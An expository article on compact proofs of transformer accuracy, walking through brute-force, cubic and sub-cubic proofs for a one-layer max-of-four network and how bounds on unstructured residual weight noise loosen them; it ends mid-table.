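# Unstructured Residual Noise in Compact Proofs of Small Transformer Performance

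## What a compact proof of a network's accuracy is

A compact proof is a mathematical guarantee about a trained neural network that takes much less computation to check than running the network on every possible input. The guarantee is usually a lower bound on the network's accuracy, for example that it gets at least 90% of all possible inputs right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues built the first compact proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), for a tiny transformer that picks out the largest of a few numbers. Jason Gross led the project, Lawrence Chan led the writing, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, funded it.

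The project began as an attempt to prove things about networks. It then became a way of grading explanations of them, as Gross told Filan (2025) in the podcast interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Understanding how a network reaches its answers should make the proof shorter, and it does, up to a point. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, an early talk on the project, Gross already listed "unstructured noise" as the remaining bottleneck, meaning the small numbers left in the weights after subtracting everything one can explain.

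### The parts of a small transformer

A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models. It reads a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The tokens in a language model are words or pieces of words, but in the toy networks that researchers use for proofs they are often whole numbers, and the vocabulary may have only 64 entries.

The simplest transformer has one layer and one attention head. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (a list of, say, 32 numbers), and a second table adds a vector for the token's position in the sequence. The attention head compares the last token's vector with the vector of every token in the sequence and gives each a score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and a slightly higher score gets a much larger weight. The head uses these weights to average the tokens'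 vectors, passes the average through further matrices, and adds the result to the last token's vector. A final matrix turns this sum into one number, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The entry with the highest logit is the network's answer.

Everything the network has learned is stored in the entries of these matrices, its weights. Most of the steps are multiplications, so one can multiply neighbouring matrices together to get tables that relate tokens directly to tokens. The QK circuit ("query" and "key") is the table that determines how much the last token attends to each of the other tokens. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") contains what each attended token adds to each logit. The last token also contributes to the logits through a direct path that bypasses the attention head. Reverse-engineering the weights, or mechanistic interpretability, means studying such tables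 until one can state the algorithm they implement. For example, one might find that larger numbers always receive more attention, whatever the last token is.

### The theorem and its two-part proof

Gross and colleagues aim at theorems of a single form:

s̄ = E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input sequence, l is the correct answer for t, and f is a score for the network's output. E is the average over all inputs, weighted by their probability. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, then s̄ is the share of possible inputs that the network gets right, and b is the lower bound that the proof establishes for that share. The same formula can also use other scores, such as the training loss, and other input distributions.

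Gross gave Filan two reasons to prove a network's accuracy rather than just estimate it from a random sample of inputs, which works well and takes little computation. First, a sample can miss a rare group of inputs on which the network behaves badly, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Second, an automated system for explaining networks would need a target that it cannot hit by cheating, and a valid proof provides one. Filan objected that average accuracy is a poor measure for someone worried about rare disasters. Gross answered that these proofs split the inputs into cases and bound each separately, so one can give the dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, though the bound may get much worse.

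The guarantee also differs from those in most earlier work on verifying neural networks, which mainly concerns robustness around single inputs, meaning that the output provably stays the same under small changes to one input. A common technique is interval propagation, which pushes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar property of a network's internals. They certify that an attention head keeps the same top-ranked token when every number in the embedded input may shift by up to a small radius. They tested 60 sentences on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. At a radius of 0.0005, one head kept its top-ranked token on all 60 sentences, while another that earlier researchers had put in the same category did so on only one.

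This is useful, and it works on a far larger network than any compact proof has handled. But by Zhang and colleagues' calibration, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 reach only 3 to 7% of the way to the nearest token swap, so a neighbourhood of that size contains none of the other sentences that a compact proof would have to cover.

It does so in two parts. One is a computation, C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a general argument, Q, which shows that for any weights whatever, the number C returns is no higher than the true expected score:

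for every network M′, C(M′) ≤ E[ f(l, M′(t)) ]

Running C on the trained weights then gives b. Since Q holds for all weights, b is a valid lower bound on the network's accuracy even when the researcher has misunderstood the network. If someone designs C around the idea that larger numbers draw more attention, and in this network they don't, C will return a low but still valid bound, perhaps zero. A bad explanation makes the bound looser, so the bound's tightness can be used to grade the explanation.

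The full written proof would consist of Q followed by a log of every step in the run of C. Q is a few pages of mathematics, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the network. The log is at least as long as the list of weights, because C has to read them. Gross and colleagues therefore ignore Q and measure the proof's length by the amount of computation needed to run C. They give this both as a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions and multiplications, and as a rate of growth as the vocabulary, the input or the network gets bigger.

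Length in this sense is the amount of computation needed to check a proof. It excludes the work of finding the proof, such as months spent studying the weights or a search for a helpful object, provided the checker can confirm that object with little computation. Two gaps remain between these proofs and fully formal ones. The researchers wrote Q on paper, not in a proof assistant (software that checks each logical step). Q also concerns exact real numbers, while C runs on a computer that rounds. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close the second gap and left it for later.

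### Length against tightness

Two proofs are always available. In the trivial proof, C returns 0 without using the weights, and Q is the observation that accuracy cannot be below 0%. In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on every possible input and returns the fraction it gets right. Q is trivial here too, because this fraction is the accuracy by definition.

Brute force gives a perfect bound, but the computation it requires soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 64, there are 64⁴ possible four-token inputs, about 16.8 million, which an ordinary computer can check. Each additional token multiplies the count by 64, so there are more than a billion five-token inputs.

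Proofs can be plotted on a chart with length on the horizontal axis and tightness on the vertical axis. Tightness is the proved bound divided by the true accuracy, b/s̄, so a bound of 60% on a network that is right 80% of the time has a tightness of 0.75. The trivial proof is at the bottom left and the brute-force proof is at the top right. Reaching any point on the straight line between them takes no understanding of the network. For example, running the network on half of all inputs, chosen from those it gets right, proves an accuracy of at least 50%. An explanation of the network is useful for this purpose when it yields a proof above that line.

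A compact proof must deal with many inputs at once. Gross told Filan that he starts by choosing a target length for the proof, for instance one that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. That length allows about 64³ cases, or some 262,000, in place of 16.8 million inputs. He then asks which three facts about an input matter most to the network, sorts the inputs by those facts, and looks for one fast calculation that covers every input in a case. He uses his knowledge of the network's algorithm to choose the facts.

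A shorter proof keeps fewer facts, and usually its bound is looser. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a comparison of ways to judge accounts of how networks work, treat this as the familiar conflict between accuracy and simplicity in scientific theories. On their view a good explanation moves the whole frontier, giving a better bound at each length. They rate compact proofs well by that standard. (Jaburi had a hand in the method: he supplied one of the proofs in the 2024 paper.)

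### Worst-case bounding

The looseness comes from whatever a proof leaves out. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They overwrite the parts of the network that should be unimportant if the explanation is right, using zeros, average values or values from other inputs, and check whether the accuracy holds up. This measures what those parts do in typical conditions, but a proof has to hold even if the unexplained parts take whatever values hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case bounding "pessimizing" or "pessimal ablation".

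A compact proof may assume a worst case that never happens. Suppose the attention head and the direct path each add a contribution to the logits, and both contributions vary with the last token. Checking every combination gives the true minimum of the sum. A more compact proof finds the minimum of each contribution separately and adds the two. If the head's contribution is worst when the last token is 5 and the direct path's is worst when it is 40, this proof assumes an input whose last token is both 5 and 40. The bound is still valid, but lower than it needs to be.

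### Rank-one approximation and what it leaves behind

The main tool for separating the explained part of a matrix from the rest comes from linear algebra. Multiplying every entry of a column of numbers by every entry of a row gives a table whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Such a table has rank one. A 64-by-64 table has 4,096 entries, but 128 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one table of that size, and calculations with it take correspondingly fewer operations.

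Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of a column and a row. In the singular value decomposition, these pieces point in mutually perpendicular directions and are ordered by size, and their sizes are called singular values. If the first is 1,000 and the second is 10, the first piece captures nearly everything in the matrix and is called its rank-one approximation. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Removing the first piece leaves the second singular value as the largest, so in this example the remainder stretches no vector by more than a factor of 10.

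Often the large piece has a meaning, such as "bigger numbers get more attention", while the leftover has no obvious pattern. This leftover, which remains after subtracting the understood structure from the weights, is called residual noise. "Noise" here means that nobody has found a pattern in it. The weights are fixed, anyone can read them, and the network gives the same logits each time it sees the same input, so the leftover isn't random in the way that measurement errors or mislabelled data are. It may truly have no pattern, or it may have one that nobody has spotted yet, and the two cases look alike.

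Small leftovers sound harmless, and in the running network they often are. Suppose that on some input four leftover terms change the lead of the correct logit over its nearest rival:

0.31 − 0.24 + 0.18 − 0.22 = 0.03

The terms nearly cancel. If the lead was 0.5 before, it is now 0.53 and the answer stands. Now suppose a proof uses only the sizes of the terms, because working out their signs would cost too much. It must allow for all four pulling the wrong way:

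0.31 + 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.95

That is more than the lead of 0.5, so the proof has to count this input as a mistake, even though the network gets it right. The mismatch grows with the number of terms. A hundred terms of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, because the typical total grows with the square root of the number of terms, while the worst case is 10.

With four terms, the remedy is to look at the signs and add. In a network, the terms come from matrix products, and finding their signs means multiplying the matrices out, which is the computation a short proof is meant to avoid. We would like an argument, requiring little computation, that the leftover terms have no pattern and so can't line up to give a large total. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that such arguments are rare because proving a lack of structure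 is hard throughout mathematics. For example, the digits of π are widely believed to be evenly distributed, but nobody has proved it.

ARC concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal and turned to heuristic estimates, made by assuming there is no pattern where none has been found. Gross is more hopeful. He told Filan in 2025 that randomness was the biggest problem to solve, but that he had met nothing that looked like a fundamental barrier to larger proofs. Results since then are closer to what ARC expected. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), an attempt to generate such proofs automatically for small language models, gives useful bounds within a single layer but not for a whole model.

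## Proofs for transformers that find the largest number

Gross and colleagues studied nearly the simplest transformer that still has something to learn. It reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63, in any order and with repeats allowed, and should output the largest. They chose a toy task because formal verification takes a lot of work to set up for any system, and because it was still unknown whether one could prove a network's accuracy with less computation than brute force at all. Four numbers is the longest input on which they could still run the brute-force proof, so one can compare the accuracy that each shorter proof guarantees with the exact accuracy.

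### The network and what it learned

The network has one layer and one attention head, and its vectors are 32 numbers long. It has learned position vectors but none of the other components that language models usually have between attention layers. Gross and colleagues trained it on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. Training took under an hour on an ordinary processor. They repeated the training with 151 random seeds, and the resulting networks had an average accuracy of 0.9992 (standard deviation 0.0015) over all possible inputs, or an average of about 13,000 mistakes per network. They reverse-engineered one network by hand and then checked that the same measurements were similar for the rest.

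To do this, they multiplied the weights out into tables and separated the effect of a token's value from the effect of its position. The result is five tables:

- how much attention each token draws, for each possible last token (the token part of the QK circuit, 64 by 64)
- how much attention each position draws, for each possible last token (64 by 4)
- what each attended token adds to each logit (the token part of the OV circuit, 64 by 64)
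- what each attended position adds to each logit (4 by 64)
- what the last token adds to each logit through the direct path (64 by 64)

The token part of the QK circuit is nearly a rank-one matrix. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so the product of one column and one row captures almost all of it. The column has one entry for each possible last token, and every entry is close to 1/8, so the last token has almost no influence on where the head attends. The row has one entry for each token the head might attend to, and its entries rise steadily with the size of the token. When a token goes up by one, its attention score goes up by about 1.24 on average.

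Softmax turns a score difference of 1.24 into an attention ratio of e^1.24, so the token 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39, and about 140 times as much as 36. With the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the head gives only about 53% of its attention to the 40. But most random sequences have a wider gap between the largest number and the others, so nearly all the attention goes to the largest.

The token part of the OV circuit has large entries on its diagonal, so attending to 40 raises the logit for 40. On average, a diagonal entry is 21.7 higher than the other entries in its row. The pattern fails for the smallest tokens, up to about 6, where some other entry in the row is larger. This hardly matters because a token that small is the maximum in only about 0.01% of sequences.

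The other three tables are small. The position scores in the QK circuit have an average size of 0.31, and when Gross and colleagues deleted them, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The position part of the OV circuit is also negligible, and the entries of the direct path are around 2.5. The model therefore attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to.

Most interpretability research would stop here, with an algorithm and some ablations to support it. A proof must also cover the sequences where the attention is split and account for the three small tables, which could in principle add up to a wrong answer.

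### Checking every sequence

On this task, the brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. The slides *Compact Proofs* (Gibson, Gross and colleagues, 2024) show all of C in five lines of code and give its result for one network as 0.9973. Gross told Filan that C takes a minute to a minute and a half to run.

None of the interpretation enters into this proof. It treats the network as a box that takes four tokens and returns 64 logits.

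### The cubic proof

The length of the next proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof depends on a property of softmax that Gross and colleagues loosely call convexity.

Take some wrong answer, and let v(t) be how far attending to token t raises the wrong logit above the right one. A negative v(t) favours the right answer. Let a(t) be the attention score of token t. If we leave positions aside for now, the attention head changes the wrong answer's lead by

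s = Σ v(tᵢ)·e^a(tᵢ) / Σ e^a(tᵢ)

where both sums run over the four tokens. The network is right if s plus the direct path's contribution is negative for every wrong answer.

Since s is a weighted average of the values v(tᵢ), it can't exceed the largest of them. This bound is valid, but it only proves an accuracy of 0%, because it allows for all the attention going to the worst token and none to the maximum, in which case the network would be wrong. A useful bound has to account for how the scores a(t) determine the attention a bad token can draw.

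Suppose the largest token and the last token together contribute −2,000 to the top of the fraction and 100 to the bottom. Two places are left to fill. Token x draws attention 5 and has v = 30, while token y draws attention 1 and has v = 40:

- x and y: (−2,000 + 150 + 40) / 106 = −17.1
- x twice: (−2,000 + 300) / 110 = −15.5
- y twice: (−2,000 + 80) / 102 = −18.8

The mixed sequence lies between the two that repeat a token. Gross and colleagues prove that this always happens: if replacing y with x makes s larger, then replacing x with y cannot make it larger. So the worst case is always a sequence whose leftover places all hold the same token. The worst token need not be the one with the highest v. In this example, y has the higher v but receives so little attention that x does more damage.

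A "pure sequence" has at most three distinct tokens (the largest, the last and one other). To cover the input [12, 40, 7, 33], we check the pure sequences [12, 40, 12, 33] and [7, 40, 7, 33]. If the model outputs 40 on both, it also outputs 40 on the original.

The same tokens can still come in several orders, so Gross and colleagues bound the effects of position in the worst case. For the OV circuit, C computes the bound as if all the attention went to the position that most favours the wrong answer. For the QK circuit, they prove that the worst arrangement puts the copies of the largest token either in the positions that draw the most attention or in those that draw the least. This makes the bound too pessimistic, but the effect should be small because position hardly affects this network.

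The last step is to go through all combinations of largest token, last token, third token and number of copies of the third token, which is at most 64³ × 4 = 1,048,576 cases. Because the five tables are computed once at the start, each case takes only a few look-ups and a softmax over four numbers.

C then has to convert the cases back into a count of sequences. Take all inputs with largest token 40, last token 33, and two tokens smaller than 40 in the other places. There are 40 candidates for each smaller token and three ways to place them, so there are 3 × 40² = 4,800 inputs. Suppose the network passes the check for 38 of the 40 candidates. Then it must be right whenever both smaller tokens are among those 38, which covers 3 × 38² = 4,332 inputs. C counts the remaining 468 as mistakes, although the network may get many of them right, for instance when a token that failed the check appears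 with one that passed.

Over the 151 networks, the cubic proof establishes an average accuracy of at least 0.953.

### Getting below the cube

A proof whose length grows with the square of the vocabulary size is too short to check every combination of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, it can check about 64² = 4,096 combinations, times small factors for the length of the input. Gross and colleagues needed several ideas to keep the proof this short without getting a bound near zero.

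#### Treating small tokens together

If the largest token is 40, it makes little difference whether another token is 7 or 12, because either would get almost no attention. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied by hand, full attention to a wrong token would typically favour some wrong logit by about 43. A token one below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, which reduces this effect to about 13. The effect is about 1.1 for a token three below the maximum and about 0.3 for a token four below. Full attention to the maximum gives the right logit a lead of at least 7 in about 96% of sequences, so the proof can ignore the exact values of tokens that are at least a few steps below the maximum. Gibson and colleagues summarise the idea as attention dominating the OV circuit.

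The proof therefore includes a table of gaps. For each combination of largest token, last token and number of smaller tokens, the table contains a number g, usually between 1 and 5. C checks that the network is right whenever all the smaller tokens are at least g below the largest. Finding good values for g can take longer than the brute-force proof, but only the checking counts towards the proof's length.

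A sequence with a token inside the gap, such as 40, 39, 7, 33 when g is 2, counts as a mistake whatever the network outputs. For the network studied by hand, this applies to about 6.9% of all sequences. Gross and colleagues sketched a way to avoid this for some of them but did not implement it.

#### Bounding components separately

For the tokens beyond the gap, the cubic proof would consider how much attention each one draws together with how much harm it does. Doing this would make the shorter proof too long, so it combines the most attention drawn by any token in the group with the most harm any of them would do if copied, as if both came from the same token. Similarly, it finds the direct path's worst contribution over all last tokens and adds that to everything else.

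This is the mismatch described earlier, where a proof assumes an input whose last token is both 5 and 40, and it weakens the bound considerably. The average bound with these methods alone is 0.349.

#### The mean+diff trick

A simple piece of algebra can avoid much of that loss. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but have time to go through only two variables at once. We could minimise f and g separately and add the results, but the total can be far too low when f and g both depend strongly on y, because the two minima may use different values of y.

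Now suppose f depends a lot on y and only slightly on x. Write f̄(y) for the average of f over x. Gross and colleagues move this average over to g:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − f̄(y)]

Each minimum runs over all the variables inside its brackets. Most of the dependence on y is now inside one minimum, where both terms must use the same value of y. The other minimum covers the small remaining variation with x.

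Here is an example in which each variable has two possible values:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f, for x = 1 and x = 2 | 9, 11 | −2, 2 |
| f̄ (average over x) | 10 | 0 |
| g, for z = 1 and z = 2 | −7, −5 | 5, 7 |

The true minimum of the sum is 9 − 7 = 2. Minimising f and g separately gives −2 − 7 = −9, because it combines an f from y = 2 with a g from y = 1. With the trick, the first part is 10 − 7 = 3 and the second is −2, for a total of 1. If the sum is the lead of the right logit over a wrong one, the trick proves that the network is right, but the bound of −9 does not rule out that it is badly wrong.

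The inequality holds for any f and g, but it only helps if f varies little with x. If f varies a lot, the result can be worse than with separate minima. Using the inequality well therefore requires knowing which parts of the network are nearly constant in which variables, and this knowledge comes from interpreting the network. In these networks the last token barely affects the attention scores, and the direct path is close to a fixed preference for larger numbers, so Gross and colleagues averaged over the last token.

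The average bound rose from 0.349 to 0.702, and the number of operations stayed the same to the nearest power of two. This rearrangement accounts for about half of the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof establishes.

#### Skipping the matrix products

The proofs so far multiply the weights out into full tables. For the QK circuit, this takes a number of operations proportional to v²d, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the width of the vectors. Since the QK table is very close to rank one, the low-rank QK proof uses the rank-one approximation exactly and adds a bound on the error from the rest. This reduces v²d to vd². A quadratic QK variant reduces it further to vd, which is proportional to the size of the weight matrices, but its error bound is looser. The same approach works for the direct path.

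There are 100 sub-cubic proofs, one for each combination of ten ways of handling the leftover in the QK circuit, five ways of handling the direct path, and whether to use mean+diff. The brute-force and cubic proofs bring the total to 102.

### Results

The table shows averages over the 151 networks, with standard deviations. The networks have v = 64, d = 32 and k = 4, where k is the number of tokens in the input. Operation counts and unexplained dimensions are rounded to the nearest power of two.

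| Proof | Growth of length | Proved accuracy | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 0.953 ± 0.009 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 0.675 ± 0.035 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 0.610 ± 0.060 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
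| Quadratic QK | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.316 ± 0.037 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The last column is an attempt to measure how much of the network each proof leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues divide each proof into parts that use known structure and parts that treat a piece of the network as a black box. The proof assumes nothing about a black box's outputs and has to compute them one by one. The unexplained dimensionality of a black box is the number of values needed to specify it. For example, a box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers has an unexplained dimensionality of 128. A proof's unexplained dimensionality is the sum over its black boxes.

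For brute force, the whole network is one black box that returns 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. In the cubic proof, the black boxes are the five tables, which have 3 × 64 × 64 + 2 × 64 × 4 = 12,800 entries in total. This rounds to 2¹⁴.

### How much of the saving comes from understanding

The cubic proof takes fewer operations than brute force by a factor of 2²², or about four million, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. With the same number of operations as the cubic proof, brute force could check four sequences.

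Part of that factor, however, comes from how the brute-force proof does its arithmetic. The cubic proof cuts the number of cases only from 2²⁴ to about 2²⁰. The rest of the factor comes from cutting the work per case from 2²³ operations to about 32. The figure of 2²³, about eight million, also looks high for a network this small. Counting the multiplications and additions directly gives fewer than 100,000 per sequence, which would put brute force nearer 2⁴⁰ operations in total. If brute force also used the five precomputed tables, it would need something like 2³⁴. The cubic proof is still about 500 times shorter than that, and its advantage grows rapidly with longer inputs.

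The convexity argument applies to every one-layer transformer of this type, as it must, since Q has to hold for all weights. Understanding that this network looks for large numbers doesn't make C any faster, but it lets the researcher predict that C will return a good bound, because the things C handles pessimistically, such as position, matter little here.

Gross and colleagues remark that the proofs that still multiply out the QK circuit use little more than the fact that the network varies more along one axis than another, that some inputs matter more than others, or at best that the network attends to the largest token and the rest is noise. Only the proofs that avoid this multiplication depend on something like "larger tokens get more attention", and even these don't use the fact that the attention scores rise almost linearly.

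They also report that, of the 102 proofs, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. I would expect this to some extent from the definitions alone.

 

Every value in a black box takes at least one operation to compute, so a proof with 2³⁰ such values can't be short. The comparison would tell us more among the sub-cubic proofs, but they show no clear trend. The low-rank QK proof has fewer unexplained dimensions than the plain sub-cubic proof but takes more operations. Adding a low-rank treatment of the direct path raises the rounded count of unexplained dimensions from 2¹² to 2¹³, although the resulting proof assumes more structure.

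No sub-cubic proof in the table takes noticeably fewer operations than the plain one. They all take 2²¹ or 2²², or two to four million. This is because the network is small. Replacing v²d with vd² saves a factor of v/d, which here is only 64/32 = 2, and only in one part of the calculation. The checker also has to confirm that the singular value decomposition is correct, which adds operations. In language models, the vocabulary is usually many times larger than the width, so the same substitution would save much more. On these networks, the low-rank proofs already give looser bounds, and their advantage lies in how the operation counts of their parts scale.

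Gross went further in the interview with Filan and said that understanding is necessary for proofs of reasonable size. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that understanding helps. One team designed all 102 proofs by hand, starting from its own interpretation of the network. Nobody has ruled out an equally short proof that ignores the interpretation, and doing so would be hard.

However, some evidence suggests that we can learn about a network from short proofs. When Gross and colleagues replaced every row of the direct-path table with the average row, the bound barely changed, which confirms that this path hardly depends on the last token. But they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the network.

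In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues ask why using more structure doesn't always give a better bound. They answer in the paper that an explanation is a compressed description, and few networks can be compressed without loss.

In the table, the bound falls by 25 percentage points from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof, before any matrix is replaced with a rank-one approximation. This loss comes from the gaps and from bounding components separately, and the mean+diff result shows how much such losses depend on how the calculation is arranged. Switching to the low-rank QK proof then lowers the bound by less than 3 points. The quadratic QK proof, which makes a cruder allowance for the leftover weights, lowers it by another 36.

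### The part that nobody shortened

Every sub-cubic row of the table includes a v²d term, even where the QK circuit needs only vd, because Gross and colleagues always had to multiply out the OV circuit in full. Their work on the QK circuit and the direct path therefore lowers the growth rate of those parts but not of the whole proof.

Unlike the QK table, the OV table cannot be approximated by a single column and row, because copying tokens requires a high entry on the diagonal for nearly every one of the 64 tokens. The network also passes everything through vectors of 32 numbers, so the table has a rank of at most 32 and can only approximate a perfect copying table, which would have a rank of 64. The approximation errors are still small enough for the correct logit to be the largest. Gross and colleagues could verify this by computing all 4,096 entries, but they could not explain how the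 weights keep the errors small, and they suggest that this is part of why they found no shorter check.

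## How small leftover errors grow when a proof must bound them

The low-rank proofs replace the QK table with a part that C can calculate exactly in few operations, plus a bound on the remainder. Gross and colleagues tried several ways of bounding one such remainder in the network they had studied by hand. The remainder's true size is 1.85. The bounds range from 2.0 to 2,732, and the methods whose operation count grows most slowly give the loosest ones.

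### The leftover in the QK table

The token part of the QK table is a product of four matrices:

E · Q · Kᵀ · Ēᵀ

E has a row of 32 numbers for each possible last token, and Ē has one for each token the head might attend to, so both have 64 rows. Both come from the embedding table and differ only in the position vector added to each row. Q and K are 32 by 32. Multiplying all four matrices gives the 64-by-64 table, and the number of operations grows as v²d.

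To avoid this, C splits each embedding matrix into two rank-one pieces and a remainder, and splits Q and K each into one rank-one piece and a remainder. Multiplying out the brackets gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. In 35 of them, at least one factor has rank one, so the whole product does too, and C computes these exactly. The 36th is the product of the four remainders. Their entries are roughly normally distributed, and a singular value decomposition shows no dominant direction in any of them.

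Softmax depends only on differences between attention scores, so a leftover error that added 5 to every score in a row would change nothing. But if it raised the score of token 39 and lowered that of token 40, some attention would move from the right token, 40, to a wrong one. The proof must therefore bound the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the leftover error.

Multiplying everything out gives a bound of 1.85 for this network and an average of 1.99 (standard deviation 0.68) over all 151 networks. The largest single entry is just over 1, so doubling it gives 2.0, which is nearly as good. But computing either bound requires the full multiplication that the low-rank proof is supposed to avoid.

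### Bounds from singular values and norms

The difference between two entries in a row equals the row multiplied by a column that has 1 in one place, −1 in another and 0 everywhere else. That column has length √2. A matrix stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value, so the difference can't exceed √2 times that value. The largest singular value of the leftover is just under 7.6, which gives a bound of 10.7. C can compute this bound from the four factors without building the 64-by-64 table, using a number of operations that grows as vd².

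This is nearly six times too high because the singular value describes the direction that the matrix stretches most. The proof only needs directions with a single 1 and a single −1, and this leftover matrix stretches all of those much less.

Another option is to multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders. These are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so their product is about 30, and the bound becomes 43. The bound would be exact only if each matrix sent the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next one stretches most. The remainders don't line up like that, but ruling it out requires examining how they combine. The four decompositions also take on the order of vd² operations, so on this network the method has no advantage over the one that gives 10.7.

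If the compute needed to check a proof grows as vd, in line with the number of weights, the checker can read each weight only a fixed number of times. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, can be computed within this limit and is never smaller than the largest singular value. Gross and colleagues knew of no better bound on that value that can always be verified faster than computing a full decomposition.

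The product of the four remainder matrices has a Frobenius norm of only about 12, which would give a bound of 17. Taken separately, the matrices have norms of a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. Multiplying these norms gives 1,932 and a bound of 2,732, nearly 1,500 times the true value. A Frobenius norm combines a matrix's effects in all 32 directions, and multiplying four of these norms treats each total as if it acted along a single direction.

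The hand-studied network isn't unusual in this respect. Over the 151 networks, the three bounds average 11.8, 46.8 and 2,670.

### The max row-diff trick

Gross and colleagues did much better with an inequality they call the max row-diff trick. For a row a and a matrix B,

max over i, j of [(aB)ᵢ − (aB)ⱼ] ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| · max over i, j of (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

The left side is the quantity we want, the largest difference between two entries of aB. The right side is a sum over the rows of B. Each row contributes its largest entry minus its smallest, multiplied by the absolute value of the matching entry of a.

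The proof takes a few lines. Fix any two positions i and j. By the definition of matrix multiplication,

(aB)ᵢ − (aB)ⱼ = Σₖ aₖ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

The difference Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ lies between minus the spread of row k and the spread itself, so the k-th term is at most |aₖ| times the spread, whether aₖ is positive or negative. Adding these bounds over all k gives the right side. Since this works for every i and j, it works for the pair with the largest difference.

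The bound can be loose because the true difference is taken between the same two positions for every row of B, whereas the right side allows a different pair for each row. Take a = (1, 1) and let B be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then aB = (1, 1), so the true difference is 0. Each row of B has a spread of 1, so the bound is 2. The top row's spread is position 1 minus position 2, and the bottom row's is position 2 minus position 1.

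In return, C does far less work. The spreads don't depend on a, so C computes them once and uses them for every row. Multiplying a 64-by-32 matrix by a 32-by-64 matrix takes 131,072 multiplications, while the trick takes only about 2,000, plus reading the 4,096 entries of the two matrices.

With four matrices, C can multiply some of them together first and use the trick for the remaining multiplication. Multiplying three of the remainders takes on the order of vd² operations and gives a bound of 7.94, which is better than the 10.7 from the exact singular value. If C first removes two leading pieces from all four matrices, instead of only one from Q and K, the bound drops to 5.67, although the leftover differs slightly. Adding the mean+diff trick makes little difference, changing the two bounds to 8.05 and 5.66, because the average row of the leftover has a length of only 0.025.

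The figure of 5.67 depends on the spreads being small. They are small because, once C has removed the leading pieces, any two tokens have similar components along each of the 32 coordinates of the vector space. Gross and colleagues found no comparable fact about how the other three matrices combine, so C has to multiply those three out, and this version of the proof can't get below vd².

#### Applying the trick at every step

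The recursive version bounds the error without multiplying any of the remainders together. C computes the 32 spreads for the last matrix, multiplies this list by the absolute values of K's entries, and does the same with Q and then E. The four matrices have a total of 6,144 entries and C uses each one once, so the amount of computation is linear in the number of weights. The bound is 97, about 52 times the true value.

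Dropping the signs can loosen the bound, as a small example shows. Multiplying a = (1, 1) by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives (0, 0), and multiplying by the identity leaves this unchanged, so the true difference is 0. If C does the first multiplication and uses the trick only for the identity, its bound is also 0. The recursive version replaces every −1 with 1, gets (2, 2) instead of (0, 0), and ends with a bound of 4.

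In the real network, the sums have 32 terms of mixed sign instead of two, and several such sums follow one another. Even so, 97 is 28 times smaller than the 2,732 from Frobenius norms, and both bounds grow at the same rate. So a large part of the first overestimate came from a poor choice of inequality.

### From an error bound to lost accuracy

Whether 97 is large depends on the strength of the pattern the leftover could disturb. To check a gap in the sub-cubic proofs, C uses only the exactly known part of the QK table to calculate how far the largest token's attention score exceeds the scores of tokens beyond the gap. It then subtracts the error bound. If too little remains, the gap must be wider, and C counts more sequences as mistakes.

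Gross and colleagues don't convert error bounds into gap widths, but a rough conversion is possible. The network divides the entries of the QK table by √32 ≈ 5.66 before applying softmax. After this division, each step from one token to the next changes an entry by about 1.24. An error of 5.66 × 1.24 ≈ 7 in the undivided entries therefore offsets one step, so the gap has to widen by about one token for every 7 units in the error bound.

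| How C bounds the leftover | Bound | Growth of cost | Tokens added to the gap (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out and compare entries | 1.85 | v²d | 0.3 |
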